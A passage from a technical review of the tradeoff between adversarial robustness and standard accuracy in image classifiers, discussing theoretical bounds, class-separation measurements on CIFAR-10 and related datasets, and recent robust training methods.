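These results explain why a learner with few examples might not become robust, but not why adversarial training would make it less accurate on ordinary images. The altered images have correct labels, so training on them ought to help.

Raghunathan and colleagues give a small example where it does not. The task is regression, so the learner predicts a number rather than a class. The true rule is y = 2x₁ + 0x₂ + 5x₃, with no noise. The learner first sees one training example, (0, 0, 1) with the value 5. Many sets of weights fit it, and the learner picks the smallest, (0, 0, 5). It then gets a second example, (1, 1, 0) with its correct value, 2, which stands in for the extra data in adversarial training. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (1, 1, 5).

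The weight on x₁ has improved, since it was wrong by 2 and is now wrong by 1. But the weight on x₂ was exactly right and is now wrong by 1. How much each mistake matters depends on how much that input varies. If λ₁ and λ₂ are the variances of x₁ and x₂, and the inputs average zero and vary independently, the average squared error is

$$\text{before: } 4\lambda_1\qquad\qquad \text{after: } \lambda_1+\lambda_2$$

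With λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, the extra example halves the error from 4 to 2. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 9, it raises the error from 4 to 10. Here, the extra example raises the error whenever λ₂ is more than three times λ₁. This happens because the learner prefers small weights, so it divides the value 2 equally between x₁ and x₂ regardless of which varies more. More data fixes this. With a third example, (1, −1, 0) with the value 2, only the weights (2, 0, 5) fit, and the error drops to zero.

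Raghunathan and colleagues argue that adversarial training does something similar on images. On CIFAR-10, the gap in standard accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as they used more labelled images. However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) reports that extra training data can lower a robust model's standard accuracy. According to Raghunathan and colleagues, that paper finds that with more data the gap first grows and then shrinks when the attacker is weak, but remains even with infinite data when the attacker is strong enough to change the true answer.

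Their remedy is robust self-training. An ordinary network labels a large set of unlabelled images, and a second network trains on these and the original images, with alterations. They proved that, for linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled data, this never raises the standard error above the ordinary learner's, and the robust error equals the standard error. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) gives a reason why labels matter so little here: one part of robust error measures whether a prediction stays the same under small changes, which a learner can check without knowing the image's label.

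On CIFAR-10, robust self-training with 500,000 unlabelled images gave these results at 8/255, under a 20-step gradient attack that is weaker than AutoAttack:

| Training method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary, plus unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with robust self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |

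The theorem guarantees no loss of accuracy in linear regression, but the neural networks still lost some. Adversarial training lost 7.9 points without the unlabelled images and 4.6 points with them, the latter measured against an ordinary network that used the same images. The remaining loss might come from still having too little data, from the difference between neural networks and linear regression, or from the task. The effect on accuracy also depends on how the attacker can change the images. When the attacker could rotate and shift images but not alter pixel values, robust training raised standard accuracy slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%, and robust self-training raised it to 95.8%.

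### Too little computation

Bubeck and colleagues doubt that a shortage of data is the main obstacle. They proved that if one of N candidate classifiers is robust, a learner can find one that is nearly as robust from a number of examples proportional to log N. A moderate number of examples is enough to rule out any one bad candidate by its mistakes, and the number needed to rule out all the bad ones grows only with log N. Even if N is exponential in d, the learner needs only about d examples, multiplied by a factor that depends on the desired accuracy.

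This seems to contradict Prach and Lampert, but the two results make different assumptions. In the case with 23 numbers, each of the 4,194,304 patterns can have either label, so there are 2 to the power 4,194,304 candidate rules, and the logarithm of that count is in the millions. Whether robust learning needs a lot of data therefore depends on how many rules could plausibly be the right one for photographs, which nobody knows.

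The learner that Bubeck and colleagues describe also has to test every candidate, which can take exponential time. They constructed a task where exponential time seems unavoidable. A simple linear rule is easy to learn and classifies ordinary inputs accurately. A robust rule also exists, and a moderate number of examples contains enough information to identify it. The robust rule depends on a few directions hidden among d dimensions. Along those directions, the two classes form well-separated patterns. Bubeck and colleagues chose these patterns so that many of their averages, such as means and variances, match those of Gaussian noise.

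A learner that works from averages over the data therefore gets almost no information about where to look. Their theorem shows that any such learner, known as a statistical query algorithm, would need exponentially many averages, even if each one were extremely precise. Most standard learning methods are of this type, including stochastic gradient descent, which trains neural networks, but nearest-neighbour classification is not. Bubeck and colleagues say they believe their task is hard for all algorithms but can't prove it. There is also no evidence that the robust patterns in photographs are hidden in this way.

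### How far a robust boundary moves

Suppose instead that the learner faces no limits and can choose any classifier. For tasks with two classes, Morris and colleagues compare the boundaries where the best robust classifier and the Bayes-optimal classifier change their answers. Within any bounded region, these boundaries are at most a distance of order √ε apart, where ε is the budget. If the Bayes-optimal boundary is smooth, the distance is at most of order ε. The bounds differ because a boundary that isn't smooth can have sharp corners. A robust classifier reduces its errors by rounding off a corner, since a shorter boundary has fewer inputs near it, and the best amount of rounding is proportional to √ε.

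This is the distance between the boundaries. The loss of accuracy also depends on how many images lie between them, and is zero if there are none. One can estimate the loss for the two overlapping Gaussian classes of Dobriban and colleagues when one class makes up 20% of inputs. At a budget of 0.5, the boundary moves by 0.69 and standard accuracy falls by about 2.5 percentage points. At a budget of 0.05, the boundary moves by 0.036 and standard accuracy falls by only about 0.01 points. The loss shrinks much faster than the budget because inputs close to the Bayes-optimal boundary are nearly as likely to belong to one class as to the other, so classifying them differently barely changes accuracy.

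The theorem assumes what Morris and colleagues call non-degeneracy. Each class must have a continuous probability density, at least one of the two densities must be positive at every point, and the difference between them must grow at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. These conditions imply that inputs occur on the boundary, where they are equally likely to belong to either class, like the brown blur that might be a horse or a deer. The conditions do not hold for classes with empty space between them, which is how people who appeal to the separation of photographs picture the data.

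Morris and colleagues also prove a version for a finite number of training examples. It assumes that both classes occur throughout the region and requires about ε to the power −Cd examples, where d is the number of dimensions and C lies between 1.5 and 3. For 3,072 dimensions and a budget of 8/255, this number has more than 6,900 digits. They prove only that this many examples suffice, not that a learner needs them, but the guarantee is of no practical use for images. The theorem supports the view that the task itself forces little loss of accuracy at a small budget, and leaves open whether anyone can in practice learn a classifier that is both robust and accurate.

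### One label for the whole budget

All these results require the classifier to give the original label at every point within the budget, even where the true label changes. This requirement produces the conflict in the stripe example of Zhang and colleagues. Liu's error-region accuracy removes the conflict by using the true label of the altered input. Bubeck and colleagues also use the true label when they introduce the problem, but they use the original label in their formal definitions. Using the true label requires someone to know it for every altered input, and image datasets supply labels only for the originals.

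Raghunathan and colleagues keep the original label but restrict the attacker to changes that don't alter the true label. This also removes the conflict, as long as someone can decide which changes meet that condition. For images, they assume that small ℓ∞ changes are imperceptible to people, and conclude that a robust and accurate classifier, the human one, exists "by definition". This conclusion depends on the assumption, which fails for some CIFAR-10 images at 8/255.

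Chowdhury and Urner (2022), in *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy*, propose that the budget should vary with the data, so that a classifier may change its answer where a change of label is justified. In the stripe example, each point's budget could end at the nearest change of label, which would give the point 0.34 a budget of 0.04 and the point 0.399 a budget of 0.001. The classifier that follows the stripes would then get a perfect score. But that score would no longer mean that every input has the same protection, and protection would be weakest where classes are close together. Applying this test to photographs would also require estimating where the true label changes, which is most of the problem of classification.

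Pang and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, work with probabilities instead of single labels. They score a classifier by comparing its probabilities for an altered input with the true label probabilities for that same input. A classifier that reports the true probabilities everywhere gets the best possible score, and choosing its most probable label also gives the highest standard accuracy, so the two goals cannot conflict under this definition.

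In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, suppose an attacker takes a typical input with label +1 whose first feature matches the label, and shifts each weak feature by 0.06. Almost all ordinary inputs that look like the altered one have the label −1, because the 10,000 weak features together outweigh the one strong feature. If the altered input has the same true label probabilities as ordinary inputs with the same features, a classifier that switches its answer to −1 is correct. This definition therefore accepts the behaviour that people want robustness to prevent, a change of answer caused by thousands of tiny shifts.

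For photographs, the outcome depends on where the true probabilities come from. If they come from people who label the altered picture and still see a horse, a network that switches to deer is wrong under this definition too, but it might be right if they come from the statistics of ordinary photographs.

### What people would have to be like

None of the limits on learning implies that people will fail to be both accurate and robust. For example, a linear classifier's failure on Nakkiran's first task is not evidence that a brain would fail on it.

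The results about data are equally consistent with human vision. If stability under small changes depends more on experience than on labels, as Zhai and colleagues argue, then years of mostly unlabelled seeing give people much more of the relevant experience than a network gets from 50,000 pictures. This explanation is plausible but not established, because none of these theorems is about how people learn to see.

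The result about computation limits algorithms that must find a robust rule from examples. People may not start from nothing, because evolution has shaped the visual system. A person could therefore use a rule that no efficient algorithm would discover from a collection of images.

Schmidt and colleagues argue that limits on every classifier can't explain why people easily recognise images that fool networks, because those limits apply to human vision too. A limit on learning can explain the difference, because people and networks learn from different data and in different ways. But the difference can't show which limit is responsible, since people would perform the same in such experiments whether networks lack data, computing time or a suitable design.

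For people, the definition of robustness matters more than the limits on learning. The usual definition makes people look less robust, because it counts their answers on invalid adversarial images as errors. Judging their answers by what people see in the altered image instead makes people right by construction, at least as a group. Human vision then satisfies the robustness premise whatever the attacker does, so the premise no longer measures how well people resist attacks.

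## Measurements of how far apart image classes lie

If photographs of different things always lie far enough apart, an accurate and robust classifier must exist, whether or not human vision is one. Yang and colleagues measured these distances in four image collections and concluded that the tradeoff is not intrinsic to image classification. Estimates from other methods vary widely. For CIFAR-10, one estimate of the best possible robust accuracy is 100%, while another is below 70%, even though it assumes a weaker attacker.

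### Distances between labelled images

The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest difference in any one pixel value. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a perturbation limit of ε = 8/255 is about 0.031. A robust classifier faces a conflict between two images of different classes only if some altered image lies within ε of both, so the two images must be within 2ε of each other, here 16/255 or about 0.063.

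For each training and test image in four datasets, Yang and colleagues found the closest training image with a different label. The search was exact, and CIFAR-10's training images alone form more than a billion pairs. The other datasets were MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet, which has nine classes made from a subset of ImageNet's labels. They shrank the Restricted ImageNet images to 64 by 64 pixels.

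| Dataset | Budget ε | Smallest train–train distance | Smallest test–train distance | r implied by the smaller distance | r divided by ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 | 18 |

In CIFAR-10, the closest test and training images with different labels are 0.220 apart, so at least one of their 3,072 values differs by 56 steps out of 255. Half of that distance, r, is 0.11, or about 28/255, which is three and a half times the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. For the training images alone, r is 27/255. In SVHN, r is much smaller, at about 12/255.

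The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few images. In SVHN, Yang and colleagues removed one noisy image and both copies of a picture labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5. In Restricted ImageNet, they removed both copies of three pictures labelled once as a cat and once as a dog, and two other training images that are very noisy. No classifier can correctly label both copies of a picture that has two different labels, so strictly speaking neither collection is r-separated for any r above zero. But the exclusions amount to 3 of 73,257 images and 8 of 257,748, so they could lower a classifier's accuracy by less than 0.005 percentage points, which is too little to explain a tradeoff of several points.

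### A robust classifier built from distances

Yang and colleagues proved that r-separation guarantees an accurate and robust classifier. For any image x, let dₖ(x) be the distance from x to the nearest picture of class k, counting every picture of that class that could ever occur. The classifier picks the class with the smallest distance. The proof follows one horse picture x through an attack:

1. Before the attack, d(x) is 0 for the class "horse", because x is itself a horse picture. For every other class it is at least 2r, because the classes are r-separated.
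2. The attacker moves x to x′, a distance of at most ε. By the triangle inequality, no dₖ can change by more than ε.
3. After the attack, the nearest horse is therefore at most ε away, and the nearest picture of any other class is at least 2r − ε away.
4. If ε is smaller than r, then ε is smaller than 2r − ε, and the classifier still answers "horse".

For r = 0.106 and a budget of 0.031, the nearest horse is at most 0.031 away after the attack, and every other class is at least 0.181 away. The same argument applies to every picture, so the classifier has 100% standard and robust accuracy.

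The published version uses the scores fₖ(x) = dₖ(x)/r. A function is L-locally Lipschitz around a point if moving a short distance from that point changes its output by at most L times the distance moved. These scores are 1/r-locally Lipschitz, so a move of r changes each of them by at most 1. The true class's score starts at least 2 away from every other score, so such a move can't reverse their order, though a move of exactly r could produce a tie. In this sense a classifier can be smooth and still perfectly accurate, as long as it changes its answer in the empty space between classes.

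The construction needs the complete set of possible horse pictures. With only the training images, a new horse picture is not at distance 0 from the known ones, and the first step of the proof fails. The theorem shows that a good classifier exists, but not that anyone can learn it from 50,000 examples. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers, learning a robust rule can take many more examples than learning an accurate one, even on separated data.

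Yang and colleagues also tested whether an ordinary neural network could represent such a rule. They trained standard designs on data that included the test images, which they acknowledge is an unfair advantage. The networks reached 100% standard accuracy and 99.99% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of up to 0.031, and 100% and 99.90% on SVHN. Such networks are therefore flexible enough to fit nearly every image in the collection robustly, but the experiment did not test them on images outside it.

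### From a sample to all photographs

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the pictures in a dataset, and that their results don't imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution. But they argue that any close pairs of pictures from different classes must be rare, since none turned up in the test sets, so high accuracy and robustness on those test sets should still be possible. They add that if the datasets represent the full range of pictures, then a robust and accurate classifier exists for all of them.

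None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images lies within 0.062 of a training image with a different label. If the test images are a random sample, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 0.03% of all such pictures lie that close to one. But this limit covers only distances to the 50,000 training images. For the classes to be well separated, a new horse picture must also be far from every possible deer picture, and the training set holds only 5,000 deer pictures.

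In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, a sample can look separated when the underlying classes are not. Yang and colleagues argue that the theorem about this task needs a budget of at least 2r, while typical budgets on images are far below r. But r in the theorem is the small average shift of each weak feature, which was 0.03 in the worked example, while r in their measurements is half the distance between the closest pair of images. The second can be large when the first is tiny, so the comparison doesn't show that the theorem fails to apply to photographs.

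Their own control experiment makes the problem easier to see. They gave the images random labels and measured the distances again.

| Dataset | 2ε | Train–train, real labels | Train–train, random labels | Test–train, real labels | Test–train, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.200 | 0.737 | 0.231 | 0.812 | 0.290 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.125 | 0.220 | 0.098 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.102 |
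| Restricted ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.000 | 0.224 | 0.000 |

With random labels, nobody could do better than 10% on new CIFAR-10 pictures, since the label has nothing to do with the picture. Yet the randomly labelled images are still more than 2ε apart, both in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST. Anyone who reasoned from measured separation to a classifier that works on all photographs would conclude that an accurate and robust one exists here too, and would be wrong. (Restricted ImageNet fails the test because it contains repeated pictures, which then get different labels.)

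Distances this large are expected under ℓ∞, because a large difference in a single pixel is enough to put two images far apart. Suppose each value in two unrelated images has a 99% chance of differing by less than 54 steps, the smallest distance between CIFAR-10 training images of different classes. If the 3,072 values varied independently, the chance that all of them differed by less than 54 steps would be about 4 in 100 trillion. The true chance is higher because neighbouring pixels vary together, but the example shows why there can be no close pair among a billion.

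The average distances suggest the same thing. A CIFAR-10 test image is on average 0.479 from the nearest training image with a different label, and 0.475 when the labels are random. In both cases, about nine tenths of the training images have a different label. If images of the same class were much closer together than images of different classes, randomizing the labels would have lowered this average a lot, but it fell by 0.004, or about one brightness step out of 255.

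Yang and colleagues instead take the experiment as evidence that real classes are further apart than arbitrary groups of images. The smallest distances support this. Random labels brought the minimum down to 0.125 and 0.098, so CIFAR-10 contains pairs of images at those distances, and the two images in each pair have the same real label. If horses and deer often lay that close together, some of these pairs would have had different real labels. The evidence is limited, though, because the closest pairs may be near-copies of one photograph.

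The datasets may also be unusual. Yang and colleagues allow that some dogs may look like cats, but note that standard datasets are quite clean and mostly leave such images out. They also warn that curated benchmarks can give a false sense of security. If the task is to label the kind of picture that gets into CIFAR-10, the lack of ambiguous pictures is part of the task and supports the claim that the classes are separated. But for labelling whatever a camera records, the dataset is a biased sample, and the distances in it are probably too large.

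### Counting the conflicts

The measurements so far report only the closest pair. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, worked out how many errors the close pairs force on any classifier. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Here the two distributions are two equally common classes. Moving an image of one class onto an image of the other costs nothing if the two are at most 2ε apart, and costs 1 otherwise. If C is the lowest average cost, then

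$$\text{lowest possible robust error}=\frac{1-C}{2}$$

Suppose a dataset has 2,000 cat images and 2,000 horse images, and at most 200 cats can each be paired with a different horse within 2ε. The other 1,800 cats must be matched with horses further away, so C = 0.9 and the formula gives a minimum error rate of 5%. Counting errors directly gives the same answer. The attacker can make the two images in a pair identical, so a classifier gets at most one of them right, and the 200 pairs force at least 200 errors among 4,000 images. By the theorem, some classifier makes exactly 200.

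Bhagoji and colleagues computed the bound from 2,000 training images in each of two classes, numbers 3 and 7 in each dataset (cats and horses in CIFAR-10). They reported mainly ℓ2 budgets because the classes were so well separated under ℓ∞ that the bounds were less interesting. Yang and colleagues cite this as support for their own conclusion and report that the lowest possible error is zero at typical budgets. The two results are hardly independent, because both come from the same kind of pairwise distance. No two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.212, so no budget below 0.106 can perturb them into the same image, and the bound must be zero.

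The ℓ2 results show that class separation is a poor guide to how hard robust learning is. Forcing chance-level accuracy required a much larger ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, which Bhagoji and colleagues took to mean that CIFAR-10's classes are better separated. Part of the reason may be that a CIFAR-10 image has about four times as many values as an MNIST image, which makes ℓ2 distances larger. Despite the larger separation measured on CIFAR-10, adversarial training stopped working there beyond a budget of 1.5, while on MNIST it worked up to 3.8.

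With more than two classes, counting pairs can understate the conflict. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to this case. Suppose a dataset has one horse, one deer and one dog, all equally common. If the attacker can turn all three into the same picture, a classifier can be right about only one, so the best robust accuracy is one third. If the attacker can make any two of them identical but never all three, a classifier can guess evenly between the two candidates and be right half the time. Dai and colleagues record every such overlap in a dataset and compute the best possible accuracy by linear programming. They found that adversarially trained networks fall much further short of the optimum with many classes than with two. At 8/255 under ℓ∞, the extension doesn't change the answer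 for the CIFAR-10 images, since three images can't overlap if no two of them do.

### A bound below 70%

Zhang and Sun (2024) reach the opposite conclusion in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*. Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve, so it is above zero only where classes overlap. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images for which a program can prove that the network answers correctly under every change within the budget. It can't exceed robust accuracy and is often lower, because the program can fail to certify images on which the network is robust.

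They first estimate how the pictures of each class are distributed. They know the exact formula for Moons, an artificial dataset of points in two crescents. For Chan, another artificial dataset, and for the image collections, they use kernel density estimation, which puts a smooth bump of probability on each known example and adds up the bumps. Next they blur each class by spreading the probability at every point evenly over everything within ε of it. They reason that robustness requires each picture to share its label with its whole neighbourhood, so overlapping neighbourhoods from different classes receive conflicting labels. Then they compute the error of the best classifier on the blurred classes. Finally, they count all the blurred probability close to a boundary between classes as lost.

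At ε = 0.15, blurring alone raised the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24% on Moons and from 5.39% to 9.66% on Chan. The bounds after the last step are listed below, next to the certified accuracy of networks that Zhang and Sun trained.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Upper bound on certified robust accuracy | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moons | 0.15 | 85.72% | 84.24% |
| FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) | 0.1 | about 75% | 73.78% |
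| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 67.49% | 60.12% |

The best published result they cite for CIFAR-10 is 62.84%, from 2023, up from 53.89% in 2017. They take this slow progress as a sign that the bound is real.

Existing networks appear to exceed Zhang and Sun's bound for CIFAR-10. The bound limits any classifier, whether or not its robustness can be certified, to 67.49% robust accuracy at 2/255, a quarter of the usual perturbation budget. The leading network on RobustBench has 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, and its score at 2/255 can't be lower. To bring it below the bound, a stronger attack would have to fool it on at least six more images in every hundred while changing pixels by only a quarter as much. Zhang and Sun also estimate that ordinary Bayes error is between 3.1% and 5.2% for FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. No classifier should then exceed 96.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the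 best ordinary one has reached 99.50%.

Most of the overlap probably comes from the bumps. Zhang and Sun prove that Bayes error is zero unless the same input occurs with two different labels, and the closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are 0.212 apart. The overlap therefore depends on how far each bump reaches into the space between the images, and they don't report the width they used. Suppose two single-pixel pictures, one from each class, are 0.212 apart, with a bell curve centered on each. For these same two pictures, the Bayes error is 0.02% if the curves have a standard deviation of 0.03, 14% if it is 0.1, and 36% if it is 0.3.

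The last step of the method can also count errors that a classifier could avoid. Suppose two pictures consist of a single number each, 0 and 0.25, and the attacker's budget is 0.1. The attacker can move the first up to 0.1 and the second down to 0.15, so a classifier that changes its answer at 0.125 is always right. Zhang and Sun's formula still gives an unavoidable error of 25%, because it first spreads each picture over everything the attacker can reach and then requires the classifier to be robust at those altered points too, which uses the budget twice. This affects only classes between two and three times the budget apart, so it can't explain the CIFAR-10 result by itself, but it means the formula isn't a valid bound for every distribution.

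Zhang and Sun answer the claim that real datasets are well separated by pointing to CIFAR-10H, a set of new human labels for CIFAR-10 images. The annotators disagreed on more than a third of the images, and Zhang and Sun attribute such uncertainty to information lost when a photograph is taken or compressed. This is a fair objection to treating every label as certain, but it doesn't support a loss of a third in accuracy. If 49 of 50 people call a picture a horse, a classifier that answers "horse" is wrong about 2% of the time, with or without a small perturbation. The whole picture counts as an error only under a stricter definition that Zhang and Sun also consider, which requires a classifier to match every label that occurs anywhere in the neighbourhood. Under that definition, the certified accuracy of their Moons network falls from 84.24% to less than 0.00001%, and they suggest that the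 requirement may need rethinking.

The limit on accuracy is looser if a few successful perturbations are acceptable. In *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024), Zhang and Sun count a picture as robust if at most a chosen share of the perturbations within the budget change the answer. They prove that the best rule under this definition gives each picture the most common answer in its neighbourhood, and that the highest achievable accuracy rises with the share allowed. This guarantee is weaker than the one in the tradeoff, because an attacker looks for the rare perturbations that work.

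### What lies between the photographs

The estimates disagree because they make different assumptions about the space between known pictures. The transport bound treats that space as empty, as if no pictures existed outside the dataset. It therefore gives no loss of accuracy from robustness on CIFAR-10, but it can miss ambiguous pictures that nobody has collected. The theorem of Yang and colleagues applies only if the space is empty for all possible photographs. Zhang and Sun's density estimate fills the space with a blend of the neighbouring classes without testing whether any photographs look like that, so it can include ambiguous pictures that never occur.

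The bound from Zhang and Sun is therefore weak evidence that robustness requires a large loss of accuracy on this task, especially since existing networks seem to exceed that bound. The measured distances are better evidence that the loss is small, because they rule out frequent close pairs like those in the stripe example. They don't rule out the construction of Tsipras and colleagues.

To settle this, researchers would need to find out what the images within the perturbation budget of a photograph show and how often a camera would produce them. More distance measurements on the same datasets wouldn't answer either question. People can judge what the images show by looking at them. For some CIFAR-10 images, a change of 8/255 is enough to alter what people see, even though the nearest image of another class in the dataset is more than six times as far away.

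## How much accuracy robust networks still give up

A working network can show that a classifier can be both accurate and robust, which distances between known photographs can't. The leading robust network on CIFAR-10 has 93.68% standard accuracy, so its level of robustness requires giving up at most 6.32 points of accuracy, assuming existing attacks measure that robustness correctly. Every network that improves on both standard and robust accuracy lowers this limit.

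### Training on 50,000 photographs

In 2020, Yang and colleagues compared ordinary training on CIFAR-10 with several robust methods. They measured robust accuracy with ten steps of projected gradient descent at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), which is a weaker test than AutoAttack. Higher values of β in TRADES and λ in robust self-training give more weight to robustness. Yang and colleagues used only labelled images, even for robust self-training.

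| Training method | Standard accuracy, test images | Robust accuracy, test images | Standard accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.81% | 0.00% | 100.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 83.51% | 43.51% | 99.84% | 93.45% |
| Robust self-training (λ = 2) | 83.87% | 41.75% | 99.73% | 85.29% |
| TRADES (β = 3) | 85.55% | 46.63% | 99.78% | 94.30% |
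| TRADES (β = 6) | 84.46% | 48.58% | 98.93% | 91.23% |

Adversarial training lowered standard accuracy by 10.3 points. The network resisted attacks on 93% of its training images, but on fewer than half of the new ones. Yang and colleagues blame the training methods for the tradeoff, because the robust networks generalise poorly. But the same pattern could appear when the task itself makes some loss of accuracy unavoidable, as in the example Tsipras and colleagues constructed.

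Yang and colleagues also measured how steeply each network's outputs change near a test image. The average was about 426 for the ordinary network, 26 after adversarial training and 13 for TRADES with β = 6. The smoother networks were generally more robust, but smoothing did not always improve accuracy. Raising β in TRADES from 3 to 6 cut the average from 22 to 13 but lowered standard accuracy by 1.1 points.

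They then added dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step and so makes memorising harder. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, dropout raised the standard accuracy of TRADES with β = 3 from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. An ordinary network with dropout reached 96.66% standard accuracy, about 2.6 points higher than TRADES with dropout.

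The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller. Dropout raised the robust accuracy of TRADES with β = 6 from 48.58% to 52.32% and hardly changed its standard accuracy. With dropout, adversarial training and robust self-training each gained more than 1.5 points of standard accuracy but lost some robust accuracy. The most accurate robust network with dropout was still 7.4 points less accurate than the ordinary one. Better generalisation recovers some of the lost accuracy, but these experiments can't show whether it could recover all of it.

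On MNIST's handwritten digits, adversarial training at a budget of 0.1 did not reduce standard accuracy. The adversarially trained network scored 99.31% on ordinary digits and 97.21% on attacked ones, while the ordinary network scored 99.20% and 59.83%. On Restricted ImageNet, at the much smaller budget of 0.005, TRADES with β = 1 lowered standard accuracy by 1.2 points and raised robust accuracy from 7.89% to 79.90%. The size of the tradeoff therefore depends heavily on the images and the budget, and CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is one of the harder cases.

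### The record on three image collections

The 2024 network from Bartoldson and colleagues was first in an April 2026 copy of the RobustBench ranking for CIFAR-10, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June. The table compares it with the leading network on CIFAR-100, which has equally small photographs with 100 labels, and with the averages Bunzel calculated. All the robust accuracies are AutoAttack scores.

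| Images and ℓ∞ budget | Robust networks | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Leading network | 93.68% | 73.71% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Average of 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Leading network | 75.22% | 42.67% | 96.08% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Average of 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Average of 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 91.00% |

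On CIFAR-10, the leading robust network makes more than twelve times as many mistakes on ordinary images as the best ordinary network. On ImageNet, where the usual perturbation budget is half as large, the ten most robust networks average 77.94% standard accuracy, and the most accurate of the 30 networks scores 81.48%.

Some of these differences come from the networks' design rather than their robustness. When Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the average accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 fell from 12.0 to 7.6 points. Two robust networks, one on ImageNet and one on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, beat their ordinary counterparts by about 0.4 points each. That is weak evidence that networks can become robust without losing accuracy, because the ordinary scores come from older training recipes, and for about half of the 184 matched networks Bunzel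 had to use a related design instead of the same one.

MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with a non-robust one, has the highest standard accuracy among the robust CIFAR-10 networks, at 95.23%. Its robust accuracy is lower than that of the most robust network.

### Data, size and the training loss

Most of the progress came with far more training images. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 500 million images, drawn from 300 million distinct synthetic pictures and the original photographs, with seven synthetic pictures for every photograph. The generators were trained on CIFAR-10 itself, so the synthetic pictures are variations on known photographs. Even so, a network trained only on synthetic pictures scored 93.27% on ordinary test images and 71.7% under AutoAttack.

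Larger networks also helped, but only when the training data grew in proportion. The previous record holder had 267 million adjustable parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.69%. With the same amount of training computation, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.59% robust and 93.11% standard accuracy using a network with only 79 million parameters, which let them train on more images.

The training loss, the number that training tries to make small, determines how a network balances the two goals. TRADES uses

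$$\text{CE}\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\,\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\text{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

where f(x) is the list of probabilities that the network gives to the labels. The first term is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability on the ordinary image. The second is small when no allowed change moves the probabilities much, whether or not they favour the correct label. Robust self-training instead adds up the losses on ordinary and altered images, with λ as the weight on the altered ones.

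Changing the weight λ mostly raises one kind of accuracy and lowers the other. When Yang and colleagues raised λ from 0.5 to 2, standard accuracy fell from 85.11% to 83.87% and robust accuracy rose from 39.58% to 41.75%. But changing the loss can improve both. With the same images, TRADES with β = 3 beat adversarial training by 2 points of standard accuracy and 3 points of robust accuracy.

### Methods that claim to harmonise the two goals

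Recent papers try to reduce the tradeoff by changing how adversarial training treats difficult images. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, found that attacks changed a robust network's outputs less on images where they succeeded than on images where they failed. They concluded that training had pushed the outputs to stay almost constant on the images where attacks succeeded, but had left the decision boundary too close to those images. Their method, RPAT, adds a term to the loss so that the outputs change steadily from the ordinary image to the altered one.

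In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied training images for which an attacker can change the model's classification with a perturbation a tenth of the usual size. Training with smaller perturbations on these images left robust accuracy almost the same and could raise standard accuracy. Their method, RAAT, combines this adjustment with a smoothness term.

| Method on CIFAR-10 | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
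|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.49% | 50.96% |
| RAAT, same network design | 87.54% | 51.76% |
| ReBAT, an earlier method | 86.66% | 55.64% |
| RPAT added to ReBAT, same network design | 87.57% | 55.79% |

RAAT raises standard accuracy by 0.05 points, less than the variation of about 0.2 points between training runs. It also raises robust accuracy by 0.8 points, which is useful, but it doesn't recover the standard accuracy lost to adversarial training. An ordinary network of the same design reaches 94.78% standard accuracy, about 7 points higher. The leading network beats both methods by 6 points of standard accuracy and about 18 to 22 points of robust accuracy, which suggests that its scale matters much more than these refinements.

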